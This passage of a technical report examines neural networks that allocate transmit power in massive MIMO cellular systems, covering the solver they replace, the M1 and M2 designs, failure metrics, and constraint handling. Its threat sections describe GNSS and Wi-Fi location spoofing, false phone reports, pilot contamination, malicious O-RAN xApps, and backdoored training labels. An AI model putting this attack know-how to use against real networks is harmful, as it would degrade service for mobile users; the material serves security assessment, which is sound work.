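# Security and reliability of neural networks that allocate power and other radio resources

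## The power allocation problem and the network that replaces its solver

A cellular network divides a region into cells, each with a base station that exchanges radio signals with the phones and other devices (users) inside it. A base station has limited transmit power, and the signal it sends to one user also reaches other users as interference. Power allocation is the choice of how much power goes to each user. Engineers formulate this choice as an optimisation problem and use a solver, a conventional algorithm that searches for the best allocation. The solver has to run again every time users move. Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks, called learned allocators, to produce an allocation directly from measurements, without a search. Researchers have studied power most closely in this way, but wireless networks also have to share out frequency bands and time slots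 (Hong and Luo, 2012, *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel*), and much of what follows also applies to those.

A learned allocator is faster than a solver but may be less reliable. A solver that converges returns an allocation within the limits written into the problem. A network trained on examples does not guarantee this by default, so it can assign more power than the base station has. Its output can also change sharply when somebody alters the input slightly, and its accuracy can drop when radio conditions differ from those in the training data. Several studies of these failures use the same simulated cellular system and two small networks, which serve as the running example here.

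### Precoding, interference and SINR

The running example is a massive MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) system, in which a base station with many antennas serves several users at once on the same frequencies. The base station uses precoding to limit interference between them. It multiplies each user's data signal by a vector of complex weights, one per antenna, so that the copies from the different antennas add up at the intended user and mostly cancel elsewhere.

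To choose the weights, the base station needs an estimate of the channel, which is how the radio path changes the signal between each antenna and the user. Users send known signals, called pilots, and the base station estimates the channels from what it receives. The running case has only five pilots and every cell reuses them, so each estimate mixes one user's channel with those of users in other cells who send the same pilot.

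Two precoders recur in this literature. Maximum-ratio (MR) precoding points the weights along the estimated channel $\hat{\mathbf h}$ of the intended user and ignores everybody else. Multicell minimum mean-square error (M-MMSE) precoding uses

$$\mathbf v_{jk}=\Big(\sum_{l,i}\hat{\mathbf h}^{j}_{li}(\hat{\mathbf h}^{j}_{li})^{\mathrm H}+\mathbf Z_j\Big)^{-1}\hat{\mathbf h}^{j}_{jk},$$

where the sum runs over all users in all cells and $\mathbf Z_j$ accounts for estimation errors and noise. The inverse matrix steers the signal away from directions in which it would disturb others. It costs far more computation than MR. In both cases the base station scales the vector to length one, so that the precoder sets only the direction and the allocation sets the power.

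The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) measures how well a user can hear its own signal. For user $k$ in cell $j$, with $L$ cells and $K$ users per cell, it is

$$\gamma_{jk}=\frac{a_{jk}\,\rho_{jk}}{\sigma^2+I_{jk}},\qquad I_{jk}=\sum_{l,i}b_{lijk}\,\rho_{li}.$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the power for that user, $a_{jk}$ is the average gain of the wanted signal, $\sigma^2$ is the noise power, and $I_{jk}$ is the interference, summed over every user $i$ in every cell $l$. The average gain of the interference from the signal meant for user $i$ in cell $l$ is $b_{lijk}$. The sum includes the user's own signal because the receiver has only the mean of its channel, so the fluctuation around that mean counts as interference. Spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, equals $\log_2(1+\gamma_{jk})$ times the fraction of each transmission block that carries downlink data.

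Both $a$ and $b$ are averages over small-scale fading, the rapid fluctuation caused by radio waves reinforcing and cancelling each other over short distances. With many antennas, these fluctuations largely even out. An allocation therefore stays good until users have moved far enough to change the averages, which happens much more slowly. This makes power allocation easier in massive MIMO than in single-antenna systems.

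### The max-product problem

The running case comes from Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah (2018), in *Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*. Later attack and defence studies took up one of the two objectives in that paper, the product of all SINRs:

$$\max_{\{\rho_{jk}\}}\ \prod_{j=1}^{L}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{jk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{jk}\le P_{\max},\quad j=1,\dots,L.$$

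The constraint is the budget, which limits the total power in each cell to $P_{\max}$. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so every user receives some power at the optimum.

Geometric programming solves this problem exactly. The inverse SINR, $1/\gamma_{jk}$, is a sum of terms, each a positive constant times a product of the variables raised to fixed exponents, and products of such sums have the same form. Writing every power as $\rho=e^{x}$ and taking the logarithm of the objective makes the problem convex in $x$, so every local optimum is global. Multiplying all powers in all cells by the same factor above one raises every SINR, because noise becomes smaller relative to signal and interference. At the optimum, therefore, at least one base station transmits at its full power budget, which places the solution on the boundary of what the constraints allow.

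Computing the power allocation takes time. Before the solver can start, the system has to compute the large-scale gains for the current user positions, generate many random channel estimates, build the precoders for each, and average to get $a$ and $b$. It then has to solve the geometric program, whose running time grows polynomially or quasi-polynomially with the size of the problem. Sanguinetti and colleagues argue that even polynomial growth can be too slow for real-time use, where the answer has to arrive before the users have moved again. The strength of this argument depends on how fast users move and how much hardware the operator has.

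### Other objectives, and WMMSE

Maximising the sum of the users' rates gives the most total throughput but may starve users with poor channels. Max-min fairness raises the worst user's rate as far as possible, which lowers the rates of the others. Hong and Luo rank the common objectives between these two, with the sum rate best for throughput and worst for fairness, and the minimum rate the reverse. The objective also affects how hard the problem is to solve. With one shared channel and single antennas, max-min reduces to a linear program, while the sum-rate problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In the massive MIMO setting, a solver handles max-min by bisection, repeatedly choosing a common target for all users, checking whether any allocation within the power budget reaches it, and narrowing the interval. The max-product objective is close to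 the sum rate at high SINR, where the logarithm of the product nearly equals the sum of the rates up to a constant factor, but it keeps every user switched on.

The usual algorithm for maximizing the sum rate is WMMSE (weighted minimum mean-square error). *Learning to Optimize* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a version for $K$ transmitter-receiver pairs with one antenna each. The smallest mean-square error with which a receiver can recover its signal equals $1/(1+\text{SINR})$, so the algorithm can replace the awkward rate formula with an error-minimization problem in three sets of variables, which it updates in turn. One round goes as follows, where $h_{kj}$ is the channel from transmitter $j$ to receiver $k$ and $v_k$ is the square root of transmitter $k$'s power.

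1. Update each $v_k$ to the value that minimises the total weighted error, given the current $u$ and $w$, and clip it to the range from 0 to $\sqrt{P_{\max}}$.
2. Set each receiver's scaling to $u_k=|h_{kk}|v_k\big/\big(\sum_j|h_{kj}|^2v_j^2+\sigma_k^2\big)$, which minimises its error for the new powers.
3. Set the weight $w_k=1/(1-u_k|h_{kk}|v_k)$, which works out as one plus the current SINR.

WMMSE repeats these rounds until it meets a stopping rule. It reaches a stationary point, where no small change in the powers improves the result to first order, but that point need not be the best allocation. Sun and colleagues noticed that WMMSE's allocations were mostly binary, with each transmitter either silent or at full power.

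They then trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 units to copy WMMSE, using a million simulated channel realisations. On random channels, the network reached 98% of WMMSE's sum rate with 10 users, 92% with 20 and 84% with 30. On channels generated from a cellular layout, it declined less, from 98% with 12 users in 3 cells to 90% with 80 users in 20 cells. They attribute the difference to structure, since channels that follow from user locations resemble each other more than independent random draws do.

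### The running case

Sanguinetti and colleagues simulated four square cells, each 250 m wide, in a two-by-two grid that wraps around at the edges so that no cell lies on a border. Each cell has five users placed at random, at least 35 m from the base station at its centre. The bandwidth is 20 MHz and the noise power is −94 dBm. The average channel gain at distance $d$ is $-148-37.6\log_{10}(d/1\,\text{km})$ in decibels. By that formula, a user in the corner of a cell, 177 m from the base station, has a channel about 440 times weaker than a user at 35 m, so one allocation may have to serve users with very unequal channels.

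*Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) reuses the public dataset and the network designs for its attacks, and gives the remaining parameters as 100 antennas per base station and a power budget of 500 mW. The original dataset has 340,000 solved examples for training and validation and 10,000 for testing. Manoj and colleagues trained on 329,000 examples and tested on 500.

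Each example pairs the positions of all 20 users (40 coordinates) with the solver's powers for one cell. The network returns the five powers for that cell and an estimate of their sum. Sanguinetti and colleagues added this sixth output to help keep the powers within the budget and to make the network more accurate. Each base station has its own trained network. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same problem and dataset, describes a central server that stores the solved examples and trains the networks offline, after which the base stations run them. Unlike the solver, which chooses all 20 powers jointly, each of the four networks chooses only the five for its own cell, and only their common input coordinates them.

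The two designs, M1 and M2, differ in width.

| Layer | M1: units | M1: parameters | M2: units | M2: parameters | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 40 | – | 40 | – | – |
| 1 | 64 | 2,624 | 512 | 20,992 | ELU |
| 2 | 32 | 2,080 | 256 | 131,328 | ELU |
| 3 | 32 | 1,056 | 128 | 32,896 | ELU |
| 4 | 32 | 1,056 | 128 | 16,512 | ELU |
| 5 | 5 | 165 | 5 | 645 | ELU |
| 6 (output) | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 | linear |

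ELU, the exponential linear unit, passes positive values unchanged and squashes negative ones towards −1. The published totals are 6,981 and 202,373 trainable parameters, both excluding the 36 in the last layer. The 2018 paper gives 6,373 for the small network. Its parameter counts fit a fourth layer of 16 units, although the same table lists the layer's size as 32, so the original small network may have been slightly narrower than the M1 of later studies. The "Model 2" of Sahay and colleagues is M2, but their "Model 1" is a different design from M1, with 256 units in its first layer.

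One pass through M1 takes about 6,800 multiplications, and one through M2 about 201,000. Compared with the solver's allocation, the small network of the 2018 paper had a mean squared error in spectral efficiency of 0.007 with M-MMSE precoding and 0.051 with MR. M2 reduced these errors to 0.003 and 0.015. Oddly, the more complicated precoder was easier to learn. Sanguinetti and colleagues suggest that this is because M-MMSE allocations depend on interference from all users, so only with M-MMSE can the network make use of every user's position. Neither design was adequate for max-min fairness, so they switched to a recurrent network with 509,829 parameters, which they concede would scale poorly to larger systems.

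The last layer is linear, so it does not enforce the budget. Its outputs can take any value, including negative powers, and the sixth need not equal the sum of the other five. Sun and colleagues could clip each output to its permitted range because each of their transmitters has a separate limit. When five users share a budget, clipping each output separately is not enough to enforce it.

### What user positions leave out

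A solver works from $a$ and $b$, which come from the channels, while M1 and M2 get only positions. Positions are enough in the simulation because a fixed formula gives the average gain from distance. Sanguinetti and colleagues left out shadowing, the extra loss behind buildings and other obstacles, because the usual model draws it at random for each user. Two users side by side would then get unrelated channels, and position would no longer determine the right answer. Sanguinetti and colleagues recommend ray tracing or recorded measurements instead.

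At a real site, a network trained on such measurements could learn the effect of existing buildings. It could not account for a lorry parked in front of a user, a change in the noise level, or a new building, because none of its 40 inputs carries that information. Sahay and colleagues note that the training labels have to capture whatever the positions do not. The network's information about the radio environment is therefore fixed at training time, so it gives the same allocation to two situations with the same positions but different channels. Better training cannot fix this, whereas a solver given fresh averages would adjust.

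Positions also come from outside the base station. In the system Manoj and colleagues envisage, users obtain their coordinates by satellite navigation, typically with an error of up to a couple of metres, and report them to a central processing unit, which feeds them to the neural network.

Other designs use radio measurements. PowerNet, the network in *Power Control in Cellular Massive MIMO with Varying User Activity* (Chien, Canh and colleagues, 2019), takes large-scale fading coefficients as input. These are the slowly changing average gains between every user and every base station, and they include the user's current shadowing. In the running case, 80 coefficients would replace the 40 coordinates. The public datasets for *Learning-Based Downlink Power Allocation in Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2023), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, offer the same kind of input for systems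 without cell boundaries, in which scattered access points serve the users. Sun and colleagues instead use the momentary channel magnitudes. Chien and colleagues doubt that this is practical in massive MIMO, because each channel vector has one entry per base station antenna and changes too quickly for a network to collect and process.

### Copying the solver or maximising the objective

M1 and M2 learn by supervised training. The solver computes powers for hundreds of thousands of user layouts offline, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the solver's powers. Sanguinetti and colleagues measure the mismatch by the relative squared error. Doing the slow computation in advance shortens the runtime. *Deep Learning based Multi-User Power Allocation and Hybrid Precoding in Massive MIMO* (Koc, Wang and Le-Ngoc, 2022), which uses labels from a particle-swarm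 search, reports a reduction of 98.6% to 99.9%.

Supervised training passes faults in the labels on to the network. Sun and colleagues show this with a toy problem, minimising $(x^2-z)^2$ over $x$ for a given positive $z$. The solutions are $\sqrt z$ and $-\sqrt z$, and gradient descent ends at one or the other depending on where it starts. A network trained on a mixture of both learned to output their average, zero, which is not a solution. This can be avoided by giving the network the starting point as an extra input or by starting the solver from the same point every time. Sun and colleagues did the latter, starting with all transmitters at full power. The max-product problem mostly avoids this fault because its convex form has no competing local optima. Chien and colleagues improved their labels by running their iterative algorithm from several starting points and keeping the good results.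 Trained on these labels, PowerNet achieved a higher sum rate than the algorithm did from a single start.

Another weakness is that the training loss compares powers, while an operator cares about rates and limits. The same error in milliwatts may barely reduce one user's rate but substantially reduce another's, and the loss penalizes an error that pushes a cell over its power budget no more than an equal error that keeps it within budget.

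Unsupervised training does away with the labels. The SINR formula is differentiable, so the training algorithm can put the network's own outputs $\hat\rho$ into it and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j,k}\log\gamma_{jk}\big(\hat\rho_\theta(\mathbf x_n)\big),$$

which is the max-product objective averaged over $N$ training layouts $\mathbf x_n$. No solver has to run, and no solver's quality caps the result. The averages $a$ and $b$ are still necessary for every training layout, though not once the network is in use. Because each SINR contains the powers of all four cells, the four networks would have to train together. And the budget now needs explicit treatment, through a penalty or a special output layer, since raising all powers without limit always improves this loss.

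Sun and colleagues prove that a network can approximate WMMSE. For channels within fixed bounds, and under a technical condition that keeps WMMSE's iterates away from zero, there is a network whose output stays within any chosen error $\epsilon$ of WMMSE's result after a set number of rounds, and its size grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, as the 84% that their own network reached with 30 users illustrates.

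### Fully connected, graph and unfolded designs

In a fully connected network like M1, every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Such a network is simple to build, but nothing in its structure represents users, so it has to learn from examples that when two users swap places in the input list, their powers should swap too. It also has a fixed number of inputs. Chien and colleagues calculate that four cells with up to five users each would need 128 separate networks to cover every combination of active and inactive users. PowerNet, a convolutional network, avoids this by entering zeros for inactive users. For nine cells and up to 90 users, it loses 2% of the sum spectral efficiency compared with the iterative algorithm. Entering zeros works for channel gains, where zero means no signal, but it would be risky for positions, because a zero coordinate is a real location.

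A graph neural network represents users and base stations as nodes, and the radio links between them as edges that carry the channel gains. In each layer, every node combines its own values with a sum or average of the messages arriving along its edges, and all nodes of the same kind apply the same small function with the same weights. Reordering the users therefore reorders the allocated powers in the same way without changing their values, and the network can run on a system of any size with the same weights. Only tests can show whether it still allocates power well at sizes absent from training.

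*Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Ye, Li and Juang, 2026) describes deep unfolding as turning an iterative algorithm into a network of fixed depth, with one layer per iteration and some parameters left trainable. An unfolded WMMSE might run five rounds of the three updates above with trainable adjustments, and it could keep the clipping in the first update so that each transmitter always stays within its power limit. Such a network needs less training data because much of the solution method is already built into its structure. Sun and colleagues decided against unfolding because resource allocation algorithms often contain matrix inversions or bisection searches, which a single layer cannot easily imitate. That objection applies less to the single-antenna WMMSE in their own paper, whose rounds consist of multiplications, divisions and clipping.

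### Where learned allocators stand in 2026

Ye and colleagues count learned power control among the early successes of deep learning in wireless communications, but say the neural network stays reliable only while its training data represent its operating conditions. Changes in the wireless network's layout, traffic or constraints can make its output differ from the solver's. They attribute the remaining gap between controlled simulation and deployable systems partly to overheads that simulations tend to omit, such as signalling, energy use and frequent retraining.

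Research has moved towards graph neural networks and cell-free systems. *EEPC-GNN ICMLCN 2025 data* (Mishra, 2025) provides the data for a graph neural network that allocates power for energy efficiency in such a system. The code is under the GitHub account of Nokia Bell Labs, which suggests interest from an equipment maker's research arm but is not evidence of a product.

This report leaves open whether any operator runs a learned power allocator in a commercial network. The studies of the running case cannot settle this because they all use the same simulated channels, with no shadowing and exactly five users in every cell. Sun and colleagues added measured data to their simulations, but the measurements came from DSL telephone lines rather than radio channels.

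## What counts as a failure and who can cause it

Assessing a learned allocator starts with listing the failures to measure. A network can keep the average rate high while it exceeds the power budget, leaves one user with a rate near zero, or produces an allocation after the users have moved, so each of these failures needs its own metric.

| Failure | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Violation rate | Share of allocations that exceed the budget or contain a negative power |
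| Broken constraint | Size of violation | Power above the budget, as a percentage of the budget |
| Lost rate | Share of the solver's objective | Network's objective value divided by the solver's on the same layout |
| Starved user | Low-percentile user rate | For the 5th percentile, the rate that 95% of users exceed |
| Late answer | Deadline miss rate | Share of allocations that arrive after the deadline |
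| Lost rate and broken constraints together | Zero-scored average rate | Average rate over all layouts, counting infeasible ones as zero |

### Choosing and reading the metrics

The violation rate depends on whether violations are counted per cell or per layout. If each of the four cells in the running case independently broke its budget in 5% of layouts, about 19% of layouts would contain at least one violation. M1 and M2 can also return negative powers, so checking only the sum of the powers can miss a violation. Outputs of 300, 150, 100, −40 and −20 mW sum to 490 mW, which is within the 500 mW budget, but a base station that treats negative powers as zero would have to transmit 550 mW.

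The size of the violation matters because the best allocation puts at least one base station exactly at its budget, where any positive error, however small, is a violation. The violation rate counts outputs of 501 mW and 750 mW equally, although the transmitter may well tolerate the smaller one.

Attack studies of the running case define failure narrowly. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) and *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) count an attack as successful when the total power in a cell exceeds the budget. By that rule, an attack that raises the total to 501 mW succeeds, but one that halves every user's rate while staying within the budget does not. Millán Santos and colleagues also chose their 500 test layouts so that M1 and M2 both gave feasible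 outputs before the attack, so their results cannot show how often the networks exceed the budget in normal use.

The natural baseline for the rate is the solver's result on the same layout, but dividing one max-product objective value by the other gives a misleading ratio. If each of the 20 users has an SINR 10% below the solver's, the product is only 12% of the solver's product, since $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. The 20th root of the ratio is 0.9, which correctly describes the typical user.

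Infeasible outputs distort any average of rates, because extra power can increase the rate. Suppose a network achieves 48 bit/s/Hz on 90 layouts where its output is feasible and 52 on 10 layouts where it exceeds the power limit. Averaging all 100 results gives 48.4, so the violations improve the score. Dropping the 10 infeasible results gives 48 but hides the violations. Scoring them as zero gives 43.2. The zero is a convention and doesn't predict what users would experience. It also treats a 1 mW overrun as a total outage, so the rate and size of violations should appear beside the score. If the base station corrects infeasible outputs before transmitting, the evaluation should score the corrected allocation.

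An average over users can hide a user who gets almost no rate. If the solver gives five users 2 bit/s/Hz each and the neural network gives four of them 2.5 and the fifth 0.1, the total rises from 10 to 10.1 while one user loses 95% of its rate. The 5th percentile over all users and layouts reveals this only if it happens to more than about one user in twenty, so detecting rarer cases requires a lower percentile. Dividing each user's rate by the rate the solver would have given that user also helps, because users in the corner of a cell have low rates under any allocation. The ratio distinguishes users starved by the neural network from those whose rates are low because they are far from the base station.

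Deciding whether an answer is late requires a deadline, which depends on how fast the users move. At 30 m/s, a user covers 3 m in 100 ms. The delay should be measured from when a phone measures its position to when the base station applies the new powers. One pass through M1 is a small calculation, and most of the delay is likely to come from collecting 20 position reports. The old powers remain in use until the new answer arrives, so the effect of lateness should be judged by the rate those powers achieve on the current channels.

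### Separating the harm of a false input from the harm of the network

When somebody falsifies the input, even a perfect solver would return the wrong powers. A fair test therefore has to separate the harm that comes from the false information from the harm that the network adds. Let $\mathbf x$ be the true input and $\tilde{\mathbf x}$ the false one, $s$ the solver and $f$ the network, and let $R(\mathbf p\mid\mathbf x)$ be the value of the objective when the base stations use powers $\mathbf p$ and the users are really at $\mathbf x$. Then

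$$R(s(\mathbf x)\mid\mathbf x)-R(f(\tilde{\mathbf x})\mid\mathbf x)=\underbrace{R(s(\mathbf x)\mid\mathbf x)-R(s(\tilde{\mathbf x})\mid\mathbf x)}_{\text{input loss}}+\underbrace{R(s(\tilde{\mathbf x})\mid\mathbf x)-R(f(\tilde{\mathbf x})\mid\mathbf x)}_{\text{network loss}}.$$

Every term uses the true channels, because those determine what users receive.

Suppose the objective is the total rate. The solver achieves 50 bit/s/Hz with true inputs and 49 with false ones, and the network achieves 45 with the same false inputs. The total harm is 5 bit/s/Hz, of which 1 is input loss (50 − 49) and 4 is network loss (49 − 45). Only the network loss counts against the network. Training could not recover the input loss, because an allocation that is correct for the false inputs is still wrong for the real users. The remedy for input loss is to protect or check the input.

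Some of the network loss may exist without any attack. If the network achieves 48 with true inputs, it already falls 2 short of the solver, and the false input adds another 2. Reporting the result on true inputs as well separates the network's ordinary inaccuracy from its sensitivity to tampering.

Budget violations always count as network loss. The budget does not depend on positions, so a solver given false positions still returns powers within the budget. Small shifts in position also cause almost only network loss. Manoj and colleagues describe shifts on the order of centimetres. In the running case, moving a user 10 cm at the minimum distance of 35 m changes the average gain by about 1%. This should hardly alter the best allocation, so if the network's output changes a lot, the network is the cause.

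The comparison assumes that the solver and the network receive the same kind of input. An operator considering replacing a solver that uses measured channels with a network that uses reported positions should count both losses against the replacement, because false positions would not have affected the old system. The input loss then comes from using positions, whichever algorithm processes them.

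### False satellite positions

Manoj and colleagues suggest that an attacker near the users could falsify their positions by satellite spoofing, transmitting forged satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. In their experiments, they change the position values directly, without radio equipment. Spoofing requires a transmitter within range of the phones, but no access to the cellular network and no knowledge of the allocator.

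Spoofing works on real phones, though not reliably. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments by one team. In the first, the team tried to make three Android phones report a position 144 km from their true one. Mostly the phones either lost their satellite position or were unaffected. The team attributed this to genuine signals on a second frequency and to positioning by mobile and Wi-Fi networks. In the second, the team jammed the real satellite signals first, then tested 18 phones with an offset of only 12 km. Far more phones reported the false position. Argo and colleagues also cite a real event in Haifa, Israel, in which several smartphones reported false positions, and note that Android has no built-in defence.

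A cheaper attack falsifies a phone's location without forging satellite signals. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) jammed satellite reception and used an ordinary Wi-Fi router to replay the identifiers of access points recorded elsewhere. The phone switched to Wi-Fi positioning and accepted the false location. The researchers put the cost of such attacks below $50.

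None of this equipment reproduces the attack that the running-case studies simulate. One difference is precision. The simulated attack shifts a position by a few centimetres, which is less than the normal error of satellite navigation. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports much larger errors from Jammertest 2024, an event where researchers test receivers under live jamming and spoofing. Attacks there mostly caused errors of 600 to 700 m in positioning from crowd-sourced network data, while most ordinary errors were less than 200 m. The four cells of the running case together measure only 500 m by 500 m, so an error of 600 to 700 m would almost always place a user outside the area that the training data cover. Errors that large are a serious test of a network, but a different test from the simulated shift.

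The other difference is that the simulated attacks are coordinated, moving all 40 coordinates, each in the direction that does the most harm. Chen, Dong and Duan show that with a single spoofer, receivers at different places all calculate the same location. Shifting the calculated locations of several phones by separate small amounts would require much finer control over what each phone receives. Spoofing would more plausibly make several users appear to be in the same spot, and an assessment can include that case directly.

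### False reports, fake phones and disturbed pilots

An attacker who controls a phone's software may be able to falsify its reported position without deceiving its receiver. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that Android lets developers replace the real position with an invented one when testing applications. Whether a base station would receive the invented position depends on how the phone compiles its report, but malicious software at the right point in that process could send any coordinates, to the centimetre. Each phone supplies only 2 of the 40 inputs, so an attacker would need to control all 20 phones to carry out the full simulated attack. A realistic test of this route would therefore alter the positions of one or a few users and leave the rest unchanged.

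An attacker may also tamper with the signalling between a phone and a base station. 5G encrypts and authenticates many higher-level messages, but *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (2026) describes the two lowest layers, which handle radio transmission and scheduling, as unprotected. It cites work in which tampering with scheduling messages could cause resources to be misallocated. The attacker needs radio equipment near the victim and detailed knowledge of the protocol, but not control of the phone.

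Fake phones are another source of false measurements. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who uses software-defined radios, which are programmable transmitters and receivers, to imitate phones and broadcast false signal quality and requests. The target is a neural network that learned by trial and error to assign blocks of spectrum. They tested the attack in simulation, with full knowledge of the network, by altering its inputs in software. The share of successful allocations fell from 82.58% to 22.26%, a drop of about 60 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 77.74% is 100 minus 22.26, so it also counts failures that occurred without an attack.

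An attacker can mislead an allocator that takes channel gains as input by interfering with the pilots used to estimate them. Jamming the pilots makes the estimates noisier and requires only a transmitter on the right frequency at the right time. Contaminating them means sending the same pilot as a legitimate user, so the attacker has to know that pilot and its timing. If the allocator uses average gains, the attacker would have to sustain the interference, because a short burst changes the average little.

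Disturbed pilots corrupt the precoder but leave the inputs of M1 and M2 unchanged, so the networks' output stays the same even though the best allocation has changed. A solver that used the contaminated averages would also err, and the two-term split can show how much of the damage would have occurred with that solver too.

### How an outsider could learn where users are

The most effective simulated attacks calculate a separate change for each layout, which requires the neural network's weights and the positions of all 20 users. Millán Santos and colleagues describe three ways to find the positions. A passive attacker listens to unencrypted broadcasts, which reveal a user's approximate area. A semi-passive attacker also sends the user messages through a social application and sees which cell carries them. Neither method can locate a user within a cell. An active attacker imitates parts of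 the mobile network and asks phones to report their position or signal strength. This is precise enough, but the researchers considered it too complex to be realistic, so they designed an attack that needs neither the positions nor the weights.

Later work weakens the claim that precise location requires an active attacker. *LTrack* (2021) presents a passive attack on LTE, the fourth generation of mobile networks. The attacker works out where phones are from the arrival times of messages and the timing commands that a base station sends to keep phones synchronised. The system was built with software-defined radios, and its listening equipment was validated in an operator's test facility. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, 2025) reviews attacks that located phones to under 6 m in LTE with a clear line of sight,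 and to within 20 m using unencrypted reports about radio beams. For 5G, *The Security Overview and Analysis of 3GPP 5G MAC CE* (2025) argues from the specifications that unencrypted beam identifiers could reveal a user's direction.

5G also makes eavesdropping harder. Its base stations concentrate the signal in beams, so what an attacker can decode depends on their location. Recording a full 100 MHz carrier takes expensive equipment, although Mansour Bahar and colleagues note that mid-range radios can capture some of the narrower control signals. They conclude that these obstacles limit passive attacks but don't make them infeasible in general. An attacker who locates users to within 6 or 20 m still has only approximate inputs for calculating a centimetre-scale change, and may do better with a change that works for many layouts of users.

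The attack that requires no positions or weights still requires data. Millán Santos and colleagues calculated their changes on M2 and applied them to M1, using 1,500 samples from the public training set that both networks share. To attack an operator's private network, an attacker would have to obtain similar data or simulate the site well enough to train a substitute.

### Applications inside an open radio access network

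An insider could know the positions, see the allocator's outputs and alter its inputs. Open radio access networks (O-RAN) make such insiders more likely because they let operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. O-RAN splits a base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, and adds two controllers that run third-party applications. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which act within 10 ms to 1 s. The non-real-time controller hosts rApps, which work on longer timescales and can train and update models. Since average gains change slowly, a power allocator could plausibly run as an xApp.

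The xApps exchange measurements through a database called the shared data layer. If an allocator read user positions from it, a malicious application with write access could change all 40 coordinates by any amount. This route fits the simulated attacks best of those discussed here.

That permission is harder to get on some installations than on others. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, list the safeguards in the O-RAN specifications, which include signed packages, certificates for each application and access rights tied to its role. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) reports that the database lacks robust authentication, citing sources that include a study by the O-RAN working group on security. Both can be true because a platform may not yet implement what the specifications require, so an assessor has to examine the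 actual controller. Gajjar and colleagues also identify gaps that remain when the safeguards are in place. Harmful code can lie dormant during vetting, most controllers do not monitor what applications do after installation, and a careless configuration can grant write access to an application that only needs read access.

Besides applications, cells and outside companies can cause failures. *Rogue Cell* (2025) studies an untrusted cell that sends misleading data to a traffic-steering xApp. Outside companies may receive network analytics through an authorised interface. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a subscriber passed the data to a jammer, which could then transmit only when it would do the most harm.

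Gajjar and colleagues attacked applications without access to their weights by recording each application's inputs and decisions and training a copy on them. They tested the attack over the air, on an LTE and 5G testbed, against an xApp that detects interference, and in an emulator against an rApp that switches cells off to save power. Neither application allocates power, so the experiments support the access route and the copying method but don't show how much an allocator would lose. Gajjar and colleagues cite the malware attack on SK Telecom in South Korea, which leaked 26.96 million user records, as evidence that intruders do get into operators' systems, though that breach involved subscriber data, not radio control.

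### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering the examples a network learns from. Gajjar and colleagues also use the term for false measurements sent to a network in operation. These affect only the allocations made from them, while a poisoned example can affect every allocation until somebody retrains the network.

In the running case, the target would be the central server that trains the networks. An attacker with write access could raise the powers in many labels, but this would probably show up as poor accuracy on clean test data. A backdoor is subtler. The attacker alters only examples with a particular pattern, such as two users at chosen coordinates, so that the network allocates too much power when that pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise. Neither attack requires access to the network's weights, but the attacker has to know the data format and, for a backdoor,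 be able to produce the pattern later.

An attack can come through a supplier. Gajjar and colleagues cite a warning that an attacker could modify the training data at a trusted application vendor, and the operator would then receive a correctly signed but compromised product. Unsupervised training removes the solver's labels as a target, but it still depends on the layouts and channel gains.

Attackers may also poison data without access to any server. Liu and Papadimitratos warn that when a spoofed phone shares its location, the location provider may add the false position to the database it uses for network-based positioning. *Guardian Positioning System* reports related field evidence from Jammertest 2024, where crowd-sourced location databases failed. An allocator trained on measurements from users' phones, rather than on simulated channels, would face the same risk.

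For the max-product problem, a trusted solver can check the labels directly by recomputing the best allocation for any stored layout, which would expose an altered label. Checking a random sample would catch widespread changes but could easily miss a backdoor. If an attacker had altered 100 of the 329,000 training examples, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only 0.3 of them on average.

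## Making every output satisfy the constraints

The power budget is a fixed number of milliwatts for every layout of users, so a few arithmetic operations after the network's last layer enforce it exactly. A minimum rate for each user is harder to enforce because the acceptable allocations depend on the channels, which change with every layout, and sometimes no allocation is acceptable. Methods for handling constraints range from extra terms in the training loss, which only make violations rarer, to output layers that rule them out.

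### Methods that act only during training

The sixth output of M1 and M2, the predicted total, gives the weakest protection because the linear last layer does not enforce that total. It also adds little information. The last layer computes all six outputs as weighted sums of the same five numbers, so in general the sixth can be calculated from the other five by a fixed formula. Even when it matches their sum exactly, that sum can be 540 mW. Any benefit comes from training, where the extra label gives errors in the total more weight.

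A network trained to imitate the solver is likely to exceed the power budget. In every layout, the label for at least one cell uses the full 500 mW. If the network's errors in that cell's total are positive as often as negative, about half of its outputs break the budget. Training on labels scaled down to 490 mW leaves a 10 mW margin and weakens each user's signal by only 0.09 dB, but the network still breaks the budget when it overshoots by more than 10 mW.

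A penalty adds the violation to the training loss. For constraints written as $g(\mathbf p)\le 0$ and an objective $R$, the usual form is

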